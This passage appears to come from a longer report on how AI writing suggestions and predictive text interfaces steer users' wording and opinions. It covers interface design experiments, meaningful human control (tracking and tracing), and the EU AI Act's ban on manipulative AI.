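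She may also find it hard to take the sentence back. A person who speaks easily can say "Sorry, that isn't what I meant" in a couple of seconds. Writing that at two words a minute takes three minutes, by which time the nurse may have left. Her silence is therefore weak evidence that she agrees with the sentence.

A speech BCI may produce words that a person did not mean, even if they composed the whole sentence. If the man with the implant lets a mostly correct sentence stand, he is presumably content for listeners to understand the gist. Quoting it word for word, for example in a dispute at work, could attribute to him a word he never tried to say. If he never approved the sentence, the error is a system error, and he should not have to answer for it.

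## Which interface designs leave more of the choice to the writer?

Designers can change when suggestions appear, how many there are, how long they are and how much space each one gets. In experiments, showing fewer suggestions and wording them more tentatively each lowered the share of text that came from the model. Other changes mainly affected writers' speed, satisfaction or sense of control. Bhat and colleagues' interviews showed that writers can feel more in control without being steered less.

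There is less evidence on how interface design affects opinions. The list of arguments in the experiment on standardised testing suggests that how ideas are delivered matters, but none of the experiments below tested whether a design makes opinions shift less.

### Suggestions on request

If suggestions appear only when the writer presses a key, she can work out her own idea first. The resident commenting on the street closure could write her point about the bus route and then ask for help with the wording.

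Suggestions can influence people even if they appear only on request. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) recruited 131 people through an American university's health system. Each wrote three argumentative essays, one without AI, one with sentence-long suggestions and one with paragraph-long suggestions. Writers had to press Tab to see a suggestion. They felt that the essays they wrote with AI were less their own, and they reported that the AI had influenced them. The experiment had no group with automatic suggestions, so it can't show whether having to ask reduced the influence.

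Requesting suggestions takes one keystroke, which is quick for a fast typist but slow for someone like the gaze typist who took 3.5 to 5 seconds per keystroke. Requesting a list before every word of a ten-word sentence would add 35 to 50 seconds, so he would probably need a setting that turns suggestions on for a whole message.

### A delay before suggestions appear

Some interfaces delay suggestions until the writer has stopped typing for a set time, so they don't interrupt someone who already knows what to write. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) used a delay of a quarter of a second. The studies of essays about social media used delays of up to about two seconds. None of these studies varied the delay, so they don't show what a longer one would do.

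A longer delay before suggestions appear might remove the wrong ones. Suppose a writer pauses for three seconds to find a word and ten seconds to decide on her next point. A five-second delay would prevent a suggestion during the first pause, when it would probably have supplied only a word, but still allow one during the second, when it could supply the point.

In a pilot by Buschek and colleagues, the suggestion lists took 1.1 seconds on average to load, and 13 of the 30 participants complained about the wait.

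Software can also show a suggestion only when the model is confident in it, as Gmail's Smart Compose does. This reduces interruptions, but the remaining suggestions are the most predictable ones. Showing fewer suggestions doesn't necessarily reduce their influence. In the experiment by Arnold and colleagues, showing only high-confidence suggestions shortened captions at least as much as showing suggestions constantly.

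Bhat and colleagues recommend showing inline completions only when the writer's direction is clear, and moving suggestions that could change her topic or opinion to a sidebar. This would separate help with wording from help with content. They didn't test the idea, and the software would have to judge correctly when a writer has settled on a direction.

### One option or several

A single polished completion can look like the default way to continue, so Bhat and colleagues also recommend offering alternatives. The writer could then compare phrases instead of just accepting or rejecting one.

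Buschek and colleagues had 156 people each write four short emails, with zero, one, three or six suggestions at a time. The suggestions were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on Enron emails.

| Suggestions at a time | Lists from which people used a suggestion | Suggested words per email | Accepted suggestions that people edited | Time per email |
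|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 196 s |
| One | 10% | 14.7 | 26% | 188 s |
| Three | 15% | 21.5 | 20% | 209 s |
| Six | 19% | 19.7 | 18% | 247 s |

The emails stayed about the same length, so the share of suggested words rose from about a third of the text with one suggestion to about 45% with three. People also took significantly longer with six suggestions than with one or none.

Buschek and colleagues think a longer list helped people find a phrase that suited them, and the lower editing rate supports this. But people may also leave a phrase unedited because it is good enough. The wording of the emails was different with suggestions. In birthday messages, phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common without suggestions as with them. Phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with suggestions.

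The order of suggestions may also affect which ones people choose. When people saw three suggestions, they selected 7.3% of those in first place and 4.0% of those in third. The first suggestion was also the most likely one, and pressing Tab selected it, so we can't tell how much its position contributed to the difference. Shuffling the list would remove any advantage of coming first, but people would have to search longer for the phrase they wanted.

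For slow typists, a shorter list of predictions may reduce speed only slightly or not at all. Adhikary, Isom and Vertanen (2022), in *The Impact of Number of Predictions on User Performance*, imitated typing by gaze with a keyboard on which people selected a key by holding the mouse pointer over it for a second. The 160 participants, who had no motor impairments, copied phrases with between two and nine prediction slots, with 20 people assigned to each number of slots.

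Participants' average speed ranged from 9.1 words a minute with two slots to 11.0 with seven, but the differences were not statistically significant. Keystroke savings rose from 32% with two slots to 51% with six, then levelled off. Checking the extra words probably took up the time saved on typing. With only 20 people per group, the study could have missed a small difference in speed. Adhikary and colleagues also point out that some AAC users find every selection tiring, so a longer list could help them even if it doesn't make them faster.

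Because participants copied set phrases, this experiment can't show whether a longer list steers people more. But the keyboard's leftmost slot could protect a writer's choice. Once she had started a word, it showed exactly what she had typed, so she could keep an unusual word with a single selection. Every version of the keyboard had this slot, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

### Options chosen to differ

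Three suggestions give a writer little choice if they are "good for the environment", "good for air quality" and "good for the planet". Buschek and colleagues showed writers the most likely phrases without trying to make them different from each other. Google's Smart Reply chose its short replies as a set, for example by including both a positive and a negative one.

A more varied set of suggestions might give the resident an argument for the plan, an argument against it and a question about the bus route. This could weaken the pull towards one side, because she wouldn't have to think of every objection herself. It would also help her see whether each suggestion supports the plan.

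More varied suggestions make the list less likely to contain the word the writer wants. In the earlier example, a list of "office", "station" and "party" would include the right word 87.5% of the time. Replacing "party" with "library", which has a probability of 1/16, would lower this to about 81%. That may be a small loss when someone is commenting on a public issue, but it serves no purpose when they are just telling a friend where to meet.

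Someone also has to decide which differences between suggestions matter. If one suggestion supports the plan and another opposes it, but both are about air quality, the model has still set the topic. Always including an opposing view could also give a weak argument more prominence than it deserves.

### Words, sentences and paragraphs

A single-word suggestion leaves most of the sentence to the writer. Buschek and colleagues cite earlier research in which people writing restaurant reviews treated suggested phrases as ideas for what to say or how to say it, and single words more as predictions of what they were typing. This fits the positive bias that Arnold and colleagues found in suggested phrases but not in single words.

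Dhillon and colleagues compared longer suggestions, using GPT-3. The table shows how each kind changed the results compared with writing without AI.

| Measure | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the essay was their own (1–20) | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Influence that people reported (1–20) | +5.1 | +5.9 |
| Satisfaction with the essay (1–20) | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Writing quality (1–7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
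| Writing speed | No clear change | Roughly a fifth faster |

People felt more ownership of their essays with sentence suggestions than with paragraph suggestions, but the essays written with sent
suggestions were slightly worse than unaided ones and took about as long to write. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that isolated sentences may have interrupted people's thinking, while a paragraph gave them a structure to work with. The improvement with paragraph suggestions was largest among people who didn't write regularly.

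The figures for influence are weak evidence about steering. Participants reported whether the AI had influenced their opinion on the topic, and the experiment on social media showed that people are poor judges of this. The difference between 5.1 and 5.9 is also small, and the reported tests compare each kind of suggestion only with no AI, not with the other kinds.

Interfaces can also give less finished help by offering an outline. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write two responses to a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion beside the text box and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer when the task was to analyse the story and a set of bullet points when the task was creative.

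They measured overlap in vocabulary by dividing the number of distinct words in both texts by the number in either. They also scored the responses of people who hadn't seen the suggestion, because two texts about the same story will share some words anyway. Seeing the complete answer raised the overlap from 0.104 to 0.128 (d = 0.90). The overlap was 0.087 for people who saw the outline and 0.082 for those who didn't, a difference that was not significant.

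This doesn't establish that outlines steer people less, because the two formats were used for different tasks, and people may copy less when they write creatively. In groups of about the same size, 22 people said they had used the outline and 15 said they had used the complete answer. An outline may leave the wording to the writer but still supply the ideas. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge that people can adopt a suggestion's content whatever its format.

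### Limiting how far probability enlarges an option

In Dasher, a designer could make likely and unlikely options closer in size. One method, often called flattening, is to raise every probability to a power between 0 and 1, then divide each result by their total so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the designer uses a power of 0.5, which means taking square roots:

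√0.9 = 0.949 and √0.1 = 0.316

0.949 ÷ (0.949 + 0.316) = 0.75

0.316 ÷ (0.949 + 0.316) = 0.25

Selecting the rarer option now takes 2 bits instead of 3.32, while selecting the likelier one takes 0.42 instead of 0.15. The gap between them halves, from 3.17 to 1.58 bits. A power of 0.5 halves the gap between any two options, whatever their probabilities.

This could make a noticeable difference to slow writers. In the earlier example, about 66 out of 100 residents settled for "good" instead of "tolerable" at the slowest speed. Halving the gap would halve the extra time to 3.3 seconds, and only about 33 would then settle for "good".

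If the model's probabilities are right, flattening them slows writing down. With the two options above, the average information the writer must supply to choose one rises from 0.47 to 0.57 bits, or by 22%. But if she wants the rarer option more than about 17% of the time, the flattened display is faster for her. Flattening can therefore limit how much a model that predicts her badly slows her down.

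Flattening takes much more space from a likely letter with a whole alphabet, because all the unlikely letters gain space at once. The table compares flattening with a cap when one letter has a probability of 0.9 and the other 25 share the remaining 0.1 equally. The cap limits any letter to 75% of the space and divides the rest among the others.

| Display | Cost of the likeliest letter | Cost of each other letter | Average cost |
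|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to probability | 0.15 bits | 7.97 bits | 0.93 bits |
| Flattened with a power of 0.5 | 1.42 bits | 5.32 bits | 1.81 bits |
| Capped at 75% | 0.42 bits | 6.64 bits | 1.04 bits |

Flattening nearly doubles the average writing time here, while the cap adds about 11%. But a cap only helps when one option is very likely. The probabilities of "good" and "tolerable" are both well below the cap, so "good" keeps its full advantage over "tolerable".

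A designer could also give equal space to selected pairs, such as "support" and "oppose", and leave everything else proportional. This would hardly slow down ordinary writing, though someone would have to choose the pairs. All of these calculations are about effort, not about whether people would write different words.

### Models adapted to the writer

A model trained on a writer's own past text should suggest words closer to the ones she would have typed, which would steer her less towards other people's phrasing. But her past text may not reflect what she thinks now. If a resident praised the council's last three plans, the model may suggest praise when she comments on the next one, even if she dislikes it.

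In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 738 people write an imaginary email asking their manager for a promotion. Some wrote alone, while others saw inline completions from GPT-4 in either a self-assured or a hesitant style. The experiment didn't vary how well the suggestions matched anyone's voice, though Bhat and colleagues cite it as a sign that suggestions in a writer's own voice can improve her sense of control.

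People given the self-assured model took an average of 55% of their text from it, compared with 45% for those given the hesitant model. About 61% of those with the hesitant model reported a lot or a great deal of control over the writing process, compared with about 49% of those with the self-assured model. Because the researchers assigned the styles at random, the results are fairly good evidence that the style of suggestions affects how much people use them.

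It is less clear that hesitant suggestions are a better design. A hesitant tone doesn't suit a request for promotion, so people may have written more themselves because the suggestions were less useful. The two styles also made no significant difference to whether people thought the assistant was made for people like them or sounded like them.

The claim about voice comes from an analysis that Kadoma and colleagues call exploratory. People who used more of the model's text generally felt less control and ownership, but this link was much weaker among those who felt the assistant was like them. For women and non-binary participants, the results imply that going from no AI text to all AI text would lower their sense of control and ownership by 2.8 points on a five-point scale if the assistant seemed least like them, and by 0.1 points if it seemed most like them.

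This is a correlation between answers to the same questionnaire, and people who enjoyed the task may have given higher ratings to everything. If the effect is real, a closer match in style might also make steering harder to notice, because a writer could feel that a message was hers even though the model had written all of it.

### Marking accepted text

An editor could highlight accepted text until the writer has reviewed it. The resident would see which sentences in her finished comment came from the model and could check whether they made the points she wanted. This might also help with the poor memory for sources that *The AI Memory Gap* found. But too much colour could be distracting, and highlighting would not mark a topic that she took from a suggestion but wrote about in her own words.

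Welzel and Vincent built an editor with a live similarity meter. The user pastes in any AI text they have consulted, and bars in a sidebar show how similar the draft is to it. Four students thought aloud while trying the editor. One saw a bar jump after pasting in some text, and another tried to lower the bars.

The meter didn't always encourage people to use less AI text. One student saw the bars and concluded that they could rely on the suggestion more. Another was reassured that the draft was less similar than expected. The trial was small and had no comparison group, so it can show that people notice the meter but not that it reduces influence. Someone could also lower the bars by rephrasing a sentence while keeping its argument, which is close to what the writers in *Reactive Writers* did without a meter.

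### Showing people the model's values

Warnings about bias did not reduce the shift in opinions in the experiments described earlier. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific approach. They asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and turned its answers into bar charts. One chart showed how important it had rated family, work, politics and religion. Then 149 people in India and the United States each wrote two short texts with inline completions from the same model.

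People who saw the charts before writing took 24% of their text from the model, compared with 36% among those who saw no charts (d = 0.40). The share fell in both countries, from 51% to 36% among Indians and from 22% to 11% among Americans. People who saw the charts also included more personal stories, such as one about a cornbread recipe that other women in a small town coveted.

The charts may not have caused all of this. The comparison group answered the 15 questions about their own values before writing, but the group with the large reduction answered them afterwards. Two other groups answered the questions first and then saw the charts, one of them alongside their own answers, and neither showed a significant reduction. Answering the questions first may therefore have affected how people wrote. The analysis also seems to treat each person's two texts as if different people had written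 them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Most of the suggestions were unrelated to the values in the charts, so if the charts had an effect, they may have worked as a general reminder that the text came from a model with leanings. Gao and colleagues could test this by showing some people charts with invented answers. They could also ask participants for their opinions before and after the task, since someone who accepts less text may still adopt the views in the suggestions.

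## What does meaningful human control require here?

A writer has meaningful control over a sentence if it depends more on her own reasons than on the model's tendencies, and if someone understands how the predictions affect the sentence and takes responsibility for that effect. Being able to reject suggestions doesn't guarantee this control and isn't always necessary for it.

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes one, intended to prevent *responsibility gaps*, in which a system causes harm and no person is responsible. People now use the term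 in many other contexts, as Veluwenkamp (2022) observes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can take part in a process without controlling it. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps launch an attack, but may have no information about it and no alternative. A writer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion before she has finished reading it is in a similar position, though the consequences are much smaller.

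Their account builds on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help, know that they should go out, and be unable to, so their decision doesn't respond to a reason they recognise. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else put there.

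### Tracking

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt it from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that people know something only if they would have believed otherwise if the facts had been different.

They illustrate the idea with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photos. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves in its training photos were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

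A sentence can match the writer's opinion by luck in the same way. Suppose the resident supports the street closure, and her software suggests supportive sentences to everyone. Her comment matches her opinion, but she might have written much the same thing if she had been undecided. To judge tracking, we need to know what she would have written if her reasons had been different, and we can't learn that from her finished comment.

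An experiment could estimate this for groups. Researchers would ask people what they think of the plan, then randomly assign each person a model whose predictions favor or oppose it. The table shows invented results.

| View before writing | Wrote in support, with a model leaning for the plan | Wrote in support, with a model leaning against it |
|---|---|---|
| For the plan | 95% | 88% |
| Undecided | 70% | 40% |
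| Against the plan | 12% | 5% |

With either model, support is 83 percentage points higher among people who favour the plan than among those who oppose it. Switching models changes support by only 7 points in these two groups, so their comments mostly reflect their own views. Among undecided people, switching models changes it by 30 points.

Tracking therefore comes in degrees, and it can be good for one writer and poor for another using the same software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that in practice people may have to set a threshold for how reliable tracking must be. They also think the threshold depends on the context, so it is presumably lower for a message about where to meet than for a comment on public policy.

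Meaningful human control also depends on which of the writer's reasons the system tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can track someone's *proximal* reasons, such as an immediate intention, while failing to track her *distal* ones, such as her larger aims. The resident may want to finish a sentence quickly because she hopes to save the bus route. A fluent completion about air quality helps her finish the sentence but doesn't help her save the route.

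According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under human control because it tracks the reasons of people other than the user, such as designers or legislators, as when a keyboard doesn't suggest racial slurs. But for a comment with the resident's name on it, her own reasons should usually come first, because the council will read it as her view.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also describes an argument that a system should track *normative* reasons, the considerations that really count in favour of something, and not merely whatever motivates a person. This standard is awkward for writing, because a company convinced that the plan is good could claim that its model tracks the right reasons when it steers everyone towards supporting it. The resident should be free to make a bad argument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for something similar, since on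 their account a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can still be in control of it.

### Tracing

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it does and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

That person doesn't have to be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

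In the case of the resident's comment, tracing can lead to different people for different results. If she reads the suggestion "The plan will bring cleaner air", agrees with it and accepts it, she can answer for that claim. But if thousands of comments now begin with air quality, she can't answer for that pattern, because she has no way to see it. Only someone at the company, or a researcher with access to the system, could understand how it happened.

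A responsibility gap can arise even if everyone means well. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Writing software could have the same problem. Its engineers may know that the model's suggestions favor one side but expect writers to check every sentence, while the writers feel responsible for their texts but assume that the suggestions are balanced.

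Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven divide the burden between users and designers. In their example of pilots who work with automatic collision avoidance, a pilot should check before a flight whether the system will let them do their duty, and its designers should make that check reasonably easy. A company that makes a writing assistant could similarly let users see which way its suggestions lean on disputed topics.

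*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies both conditions to philosophy papers written with AI. It treats tracing as a link from the text to a person's understanding and endorsement, and proposes keeping detailed records of the writing process. Authors would compile an account with AI help after each session, because reconstructing the process later would be too difficult. This might suit a research paper, but hardly anyone would keep such records for an email.

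*Meaningful human control* (2021) describes tracking and tracing as high-level requirements, and says that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet them. Developers would find simpler standards easier to apply, but four that seem plausible for text entry each give the wrong answer in some cases.

### The user can veto any suggestion

A writer who can reject any suggestion can still lack control over the range of ideas on offer. In the earlier example, the resident saw five arguments for the plan, rejected the one bad one, and ended up with a one-sided comment. Rejecting a suggestion can also fail to change what comes next. If she rejects "reduces pollution", the software might offer "improves air quality", then "makes the street healthier", and never a suggestion about the bus, however many she rejects.

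*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) makes this criticism of generative AI more widely. A user may reject one image after another while the system keeps returning to its default style. Cao argues that rejecting an output should be able to change how the work develops, and that the user should be able to start in a direction the system hasn't offered.

In other cases, people don't need a veto. Suppose the resident sets her phone to expand "asap" into "as soon as possible" whenever she sends a message. She can't reject each expansion before the message goes out, but the software follows a rule she chose and understands.

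The weapons debate contains a similar disagreement. Some scholars think an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think control can also come from an earlier decision, provided that the people who made it understood how the system would behave.

### Every text remains reachable

Dasher meets this standard because it never gives a character a probability of zero. An ordinary keyboard also meets it, as did the interfaces in the experiments where biased completions shifted people's opinions, since participants could type whatever they liked. If those participants lacked some control, the reason was something other than being unable to write certain text.

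The standard also ignores how much effort a text takes. Suppose a company sets the probability of "oppose" to one in a billion in a probability-weighted interface. The word then has a surprisal of

log₂(1,000,000,000) = 29.9 bits

A word that takes 30 bits to specify takes 6 seconds to write at 5 bits a second and a minute at 0.5 bits a second. The slower writer can still enter the word, but may well choose another or give up if they have to use it several times.

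A system can also fail this standard without taking control away. A ballot paper offers a few names and no space to write at length, but voters can still control how they vote, much as the patient asked about life support could decide with a single "yes" or "no".

A limit on the extra effort would be more useful than a rule that every text must be possible to write. For example, designers could require that opposing answers to an important question take about the same time to write. They would have to set the limit in seconds at the user's own speed, not in bits.

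### A different model would give the same result

If replacing one reasonable model with another would have changed the resident's position, the model probably influenced it. This standard is close to tracking, and researchers can test it with groups of writers. But it covers only half of what tracking requires, because it varies the model and not the writer's reasons. Software that made everyone write "I support the plan", whichever model it used, would meet the standard even though the writers' reasons had no effect on what they wrote.

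Models may also share a bias. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models from five families and found largely similar leanings across topics, possibly because developers had trained them on much of the same internet text. If the resident swapped one of these models for another, her post might shift in the same direction, and neither version would preserve her view.

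A result can also depend on the model without any meaningful loss of control. The resident may not care whether she writes "good" or "fine" and may take whichever is on the screen. A suggestion may also mention an argument she has never heard. If she thinks about it, checks it and decides it is right, she has kept meaningful control of her opinion, even though a different model, like a different newspaper, might have left her with another one.

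This standard works best when it specifies what has to stay the same. In most messages the wording can vary freely, but a change in someone's position on a public issue deserves more scrutiny, particularly if they had no new reason for it.

### The user knows how the options were selected and endorses it

Understanding the software can help a writer correct for its bias, and endorsing its influence is part of what would make that influence her own. But knowing about an influence doesn't remove it. In the experiments on public issues, warning people about bias didn't reduce the shift in their opinions, and in Rismani and colleagues' study, the people who watched a longer explanation produced letters with more errors.

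Those people didn't necessarily endorse how the suggestions were selected, but the resident does. She knows that her assistant learned from her past messages, and she likes that it sounds like her. But the more suggestions she accepts, the more it repeats what she has said before, which Cao calls a preference-locking loop. Someone's past choices can show that she used to like blue, but not whether she has a reason to use blue now. The method may therefore make it harder for the resident to reconsider, even though she fully endorses it.

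Her endorsement could itself result from the software's influence, if she has come to like its suggestions mainly because she sees them all day.

Requiring full knowledge would also be too demanding. Most people don't know how a phone ranks words, but someone who types "tomo" and selects "tomorrow" is still in control. The tracing condition allows for this, because a designer can be the one who has the necessary understanding.

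A user who asks an assistant for its opinion on a topic could easily reach the wrong conclusion about how it will edit posts on that topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared the opinions in models' answers to direct questions with the way the models changed people's posts, and found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models' answers were favourable, but their edits tended to make posts less favourable.

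### Reasons that form during writing

Tracking is hardest to apply to the undecided people in the table, because they may not have a settled reason for the software to track. Many writers find out what they think by writing. If control meant carrying out a plan that was complete at the start, they would lose control whenever they had a new idea.

Cao proposes a version of tracking that allows reasons to change. The writer must be able to form new reasons as she works and judge them for herself. These reasons must affect what happens next, and she must be able to reject the system's default direction and choose another.

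Suppose a suggestion about air quality reminds the resident that the buses run on diesel. She decides that she wants electric buses on the street instead of no traffic at all, so she deletes her opening and starts again. She wouldn't have written this comment without the model, but she has evaluated its idea and developed it in a way the software didn't suggest. If she had accepted the sentence about air quality and only later decided that this had been her main concern, that reason would not have affected what she wrote. Cao requires reasons to change the later course of the text in order to exclude such after-the-fact explanations.

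The two cases could be hard to tell apart, even for the writer. The interviewees who wrote reactively often felt in control and could explain why they had kept a suggestion, but a good explanation doesn't show that they had that reason before they decided to keep it.

Cao suggests questions that people can ask themselves. Would I still want to say this if I weren't using AI? What did the system produce that changed my mind, and why? What would I reject even if it were fluent? These questions seem useful for an essay or a comment to the council, but they would be excessive for a routine text such as "I'll see you at the station".

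Cao also separates handing over the execution of a work from handing over the judgement behind it. Someone who can't draw, for example, may still have a clear idea of what a picture should express. The distinction applies to people who depend on predictions to write at all, since a model can do most of the typing while they decide what to say.

### Nudging, manipulation and neutral displays

Most predictive interfaces could count as nudges, since every option stays available. Manipulation is harder to define. In some accounts, its key feature is that it bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by exploiting haste or tiredness; in others, it is that the influence is hidden. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* describes legal researcher Théo Antunes's classification of five forms of influence, of which only persuasion, defined as convincing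 people by logical reasoning, is positive.

Inline completions are hard to classify under such a scheme. A completion may contain a sound argument, which looks like persuasion. But it may also appear just when the writer is searching for an idea, and a company may have selected it for reasons she can't see.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list "strong nudging" alongside brainwashing and subliminal persuasion as influences that can stop a decision process from being a person's own. This implies that weaker nudges are compatible with control, but they don't say where the boundary lies.

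Defenders of nudging often argue that no display is neutral. A canteen has to put some dish at the front of the counter, and a keyboard has to put its keys somewhere. Dasher gives this argument strong support, because it would favour short words even without a language model. If a designer removed the model and gave equal space to 26 letters and the space character, each character would take log₂(27) = 4.75 bits. "Good" and a space would take 23.8 bits, while "tolerable" and a space would take 47.5.

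Treating all letters equally leaves a gap of 23.8 bits between these words, about seven times the 3.32 bits that separated the two words in the earlier example with a model.

So nobody can reasonably demand an interface with no influence, but it doesn't follow that every influence is acceptable. A newspaper has to put some story on its front page, and readers can still object if an advertiser paid to choose it.

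A display can also be neutral on a given question without being neutral about everything. With equal letter boxes, "oppose" would be 4.75 bits easier to write than "support" because it is one letter shorter. A designer who cares about this choice can make the two words equally easy to write.

The purpose of a display also matters. An ordinary model is supposed to predict what the writer will enter. If she writes something else, the prediction was wrong, and the developers have a reason to improve the model. If the company wants to promote the plan, it succeeds when she gives in and treats her resistance as an obstacle. This is a good reason to judge the company more harshly.

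However, purpose matters less for the writer's control than the writer's ability to resist a suggestion. The restaurant phrases that Arnold and colleagues studied had a positive bias that could arise without anyone intending it, and an accidental bias can change a text as much as a deliberate one. A fast typist can easily type past grey text, but someone who spends several seconds on each selection can't. The same display could therefore put mild pressure on the first writer and severe pressure on the second.

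### What the company controls

A writer can accept or ignore a suggestion, but the company determines which suggestions she sees and when, through its training data, hidden instructions, and rules for ranking and timing. Adding more buttons to the interface doesn't necessarily give her any say over these.

A small bias could leave each writer with nearly full control while giving the company considerable power. Suppose a million people comment on a national policy, and a change to the model leads one in a hundred to support it instead of opposing it. The company has then switched 10,000 comments from opposition to support, and none of the writers can see this from their own screen.

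The test of Grok on X shows that one instruction can substantially change how often a model supports one side of a debate. Tsirtsis and colleagues collected 1,170 claims that Grok generated to explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. They estimated that Grok supported the anti-abortion posts 24 percentage points more often than the others, and that the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives accounted for about 20 of those points. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

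The instruction doesn't mention abortion, so this result doesn't show that anyone at X intended it. X could change the line at any time, but it may not have understood what the line did. Cao cites a distinction between *causal* control, the technical ability to intervene, and *normative* control, in which a suitable authority intervenes with adequate information and justification. X clearly had causal control. Tracing would also require someone at X who could understand the effect.

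Several companies may share this control. One trains the model, another writes the hidden instructions, and a third puts the assistant in a word processor. Each can blame the others or the user who pressed Tab. Cao describes research suggesting that users tend to be blamed when AI-assisted work causes harm but have to share the credit when it is good. If so, making users solely responsible would add to an existing imbalance. It would be fairer to hold users responsible for what their text says and the companies responsible for biases that only they can detect.

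### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- A company or other organisation places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
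- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that those people would not otherwise have made.
- The changed behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

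The ban is broad in some ways. It can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate people, unless the effect was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban extend it to subliminal techniques that influence how people form opinions and values. The ban can also cover techniques that people are aware of but can't resist.

The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. The Commission describes physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers factors such as its severity, scale and duration. A minor influence on behaviour isn't enough, so the ban almost certainly doesn't cover a word bar that makes restaurant reviews slightly more positive, though it could well cover an assistant that deceptively led people to sign away large sums of money in their emails.

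The case would be harder if a company secretly instructed its model to favour one side of a referendum. The secrecy might make the technique deceptive, and the scale would count against the company. But a lawyer would still have to show that the suggestions materially distorted people's behaviour, and that a changed opinion or vote amounted to significant harm.

The ban doesn't extend to lawful persuasion. Inside Privacy reports that a system is likely to qualify if it operates transparently, allows free and informed consent and complies with other laws. Transparency may be easier to achieve than control, since people's opinions still shifted when researchers told them about the bias. An on-screen notice could therefore help a company's legal case without helping the writer much, though it wouldn't automatically exempt a technique that people can't resist.

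Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but only where significant harm is likely. The Commission gives the example of a therapy chatbot that gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. The ban might also cover a communication device that exploited a user's slow typing to steer them into costly purchases, depending on how a court understood the vulnerability. It would probably not cover suggestions that are unintentionally cheerful.

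These bans also impose duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI systems. The Commission expects them to build in safeguards, prohibit organisations that deploy the systems from using them for banned practices, and give those organisations instructions on human oversight.

### Do the rules miss subtle influence?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a model which changes the opinions in people's texts is a problem, but that present EU rules allow it. Sandra Wachter, the paper's senior author, says in the Oxford Internet Institute's summary that the law "has yet to catch up" with this kind of influence.

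The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they tested them, but it is unclear whether they must test for or disclose a model's tendency to push texts in one direction. The Act treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but an ordinary writing tool has no such declared purpose. It also requires a label on some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The labelling duty would therefore rarely help with a sentence that a writer has approved.

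The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on public debate and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count biased editing as such a risk without better evidence that it causes harm. Their simulation of a social network suggests how the harm could happen, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to establish the causal link.

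Their legal analysis describes the AI Act as "not yet in force", although its bans already apply, and doesn't discuss Article 5, which contains them. Including the relevant ban would probably change their conclusion only for severe cases, because it requires a material distortion and significant harm, while the influence that concerns them is slight in each text and spread over many people.

That high threshold makes sense, because a law against every display that makes one word easier to enter than another would ban every keyboard. A less drastic law would require companies to measure which way their writing tools shift texts on disputed topics and to publish the results. This wouldn't stop the influence, but outsiders could check it, and the companies could no longer say that they didn't know about it.
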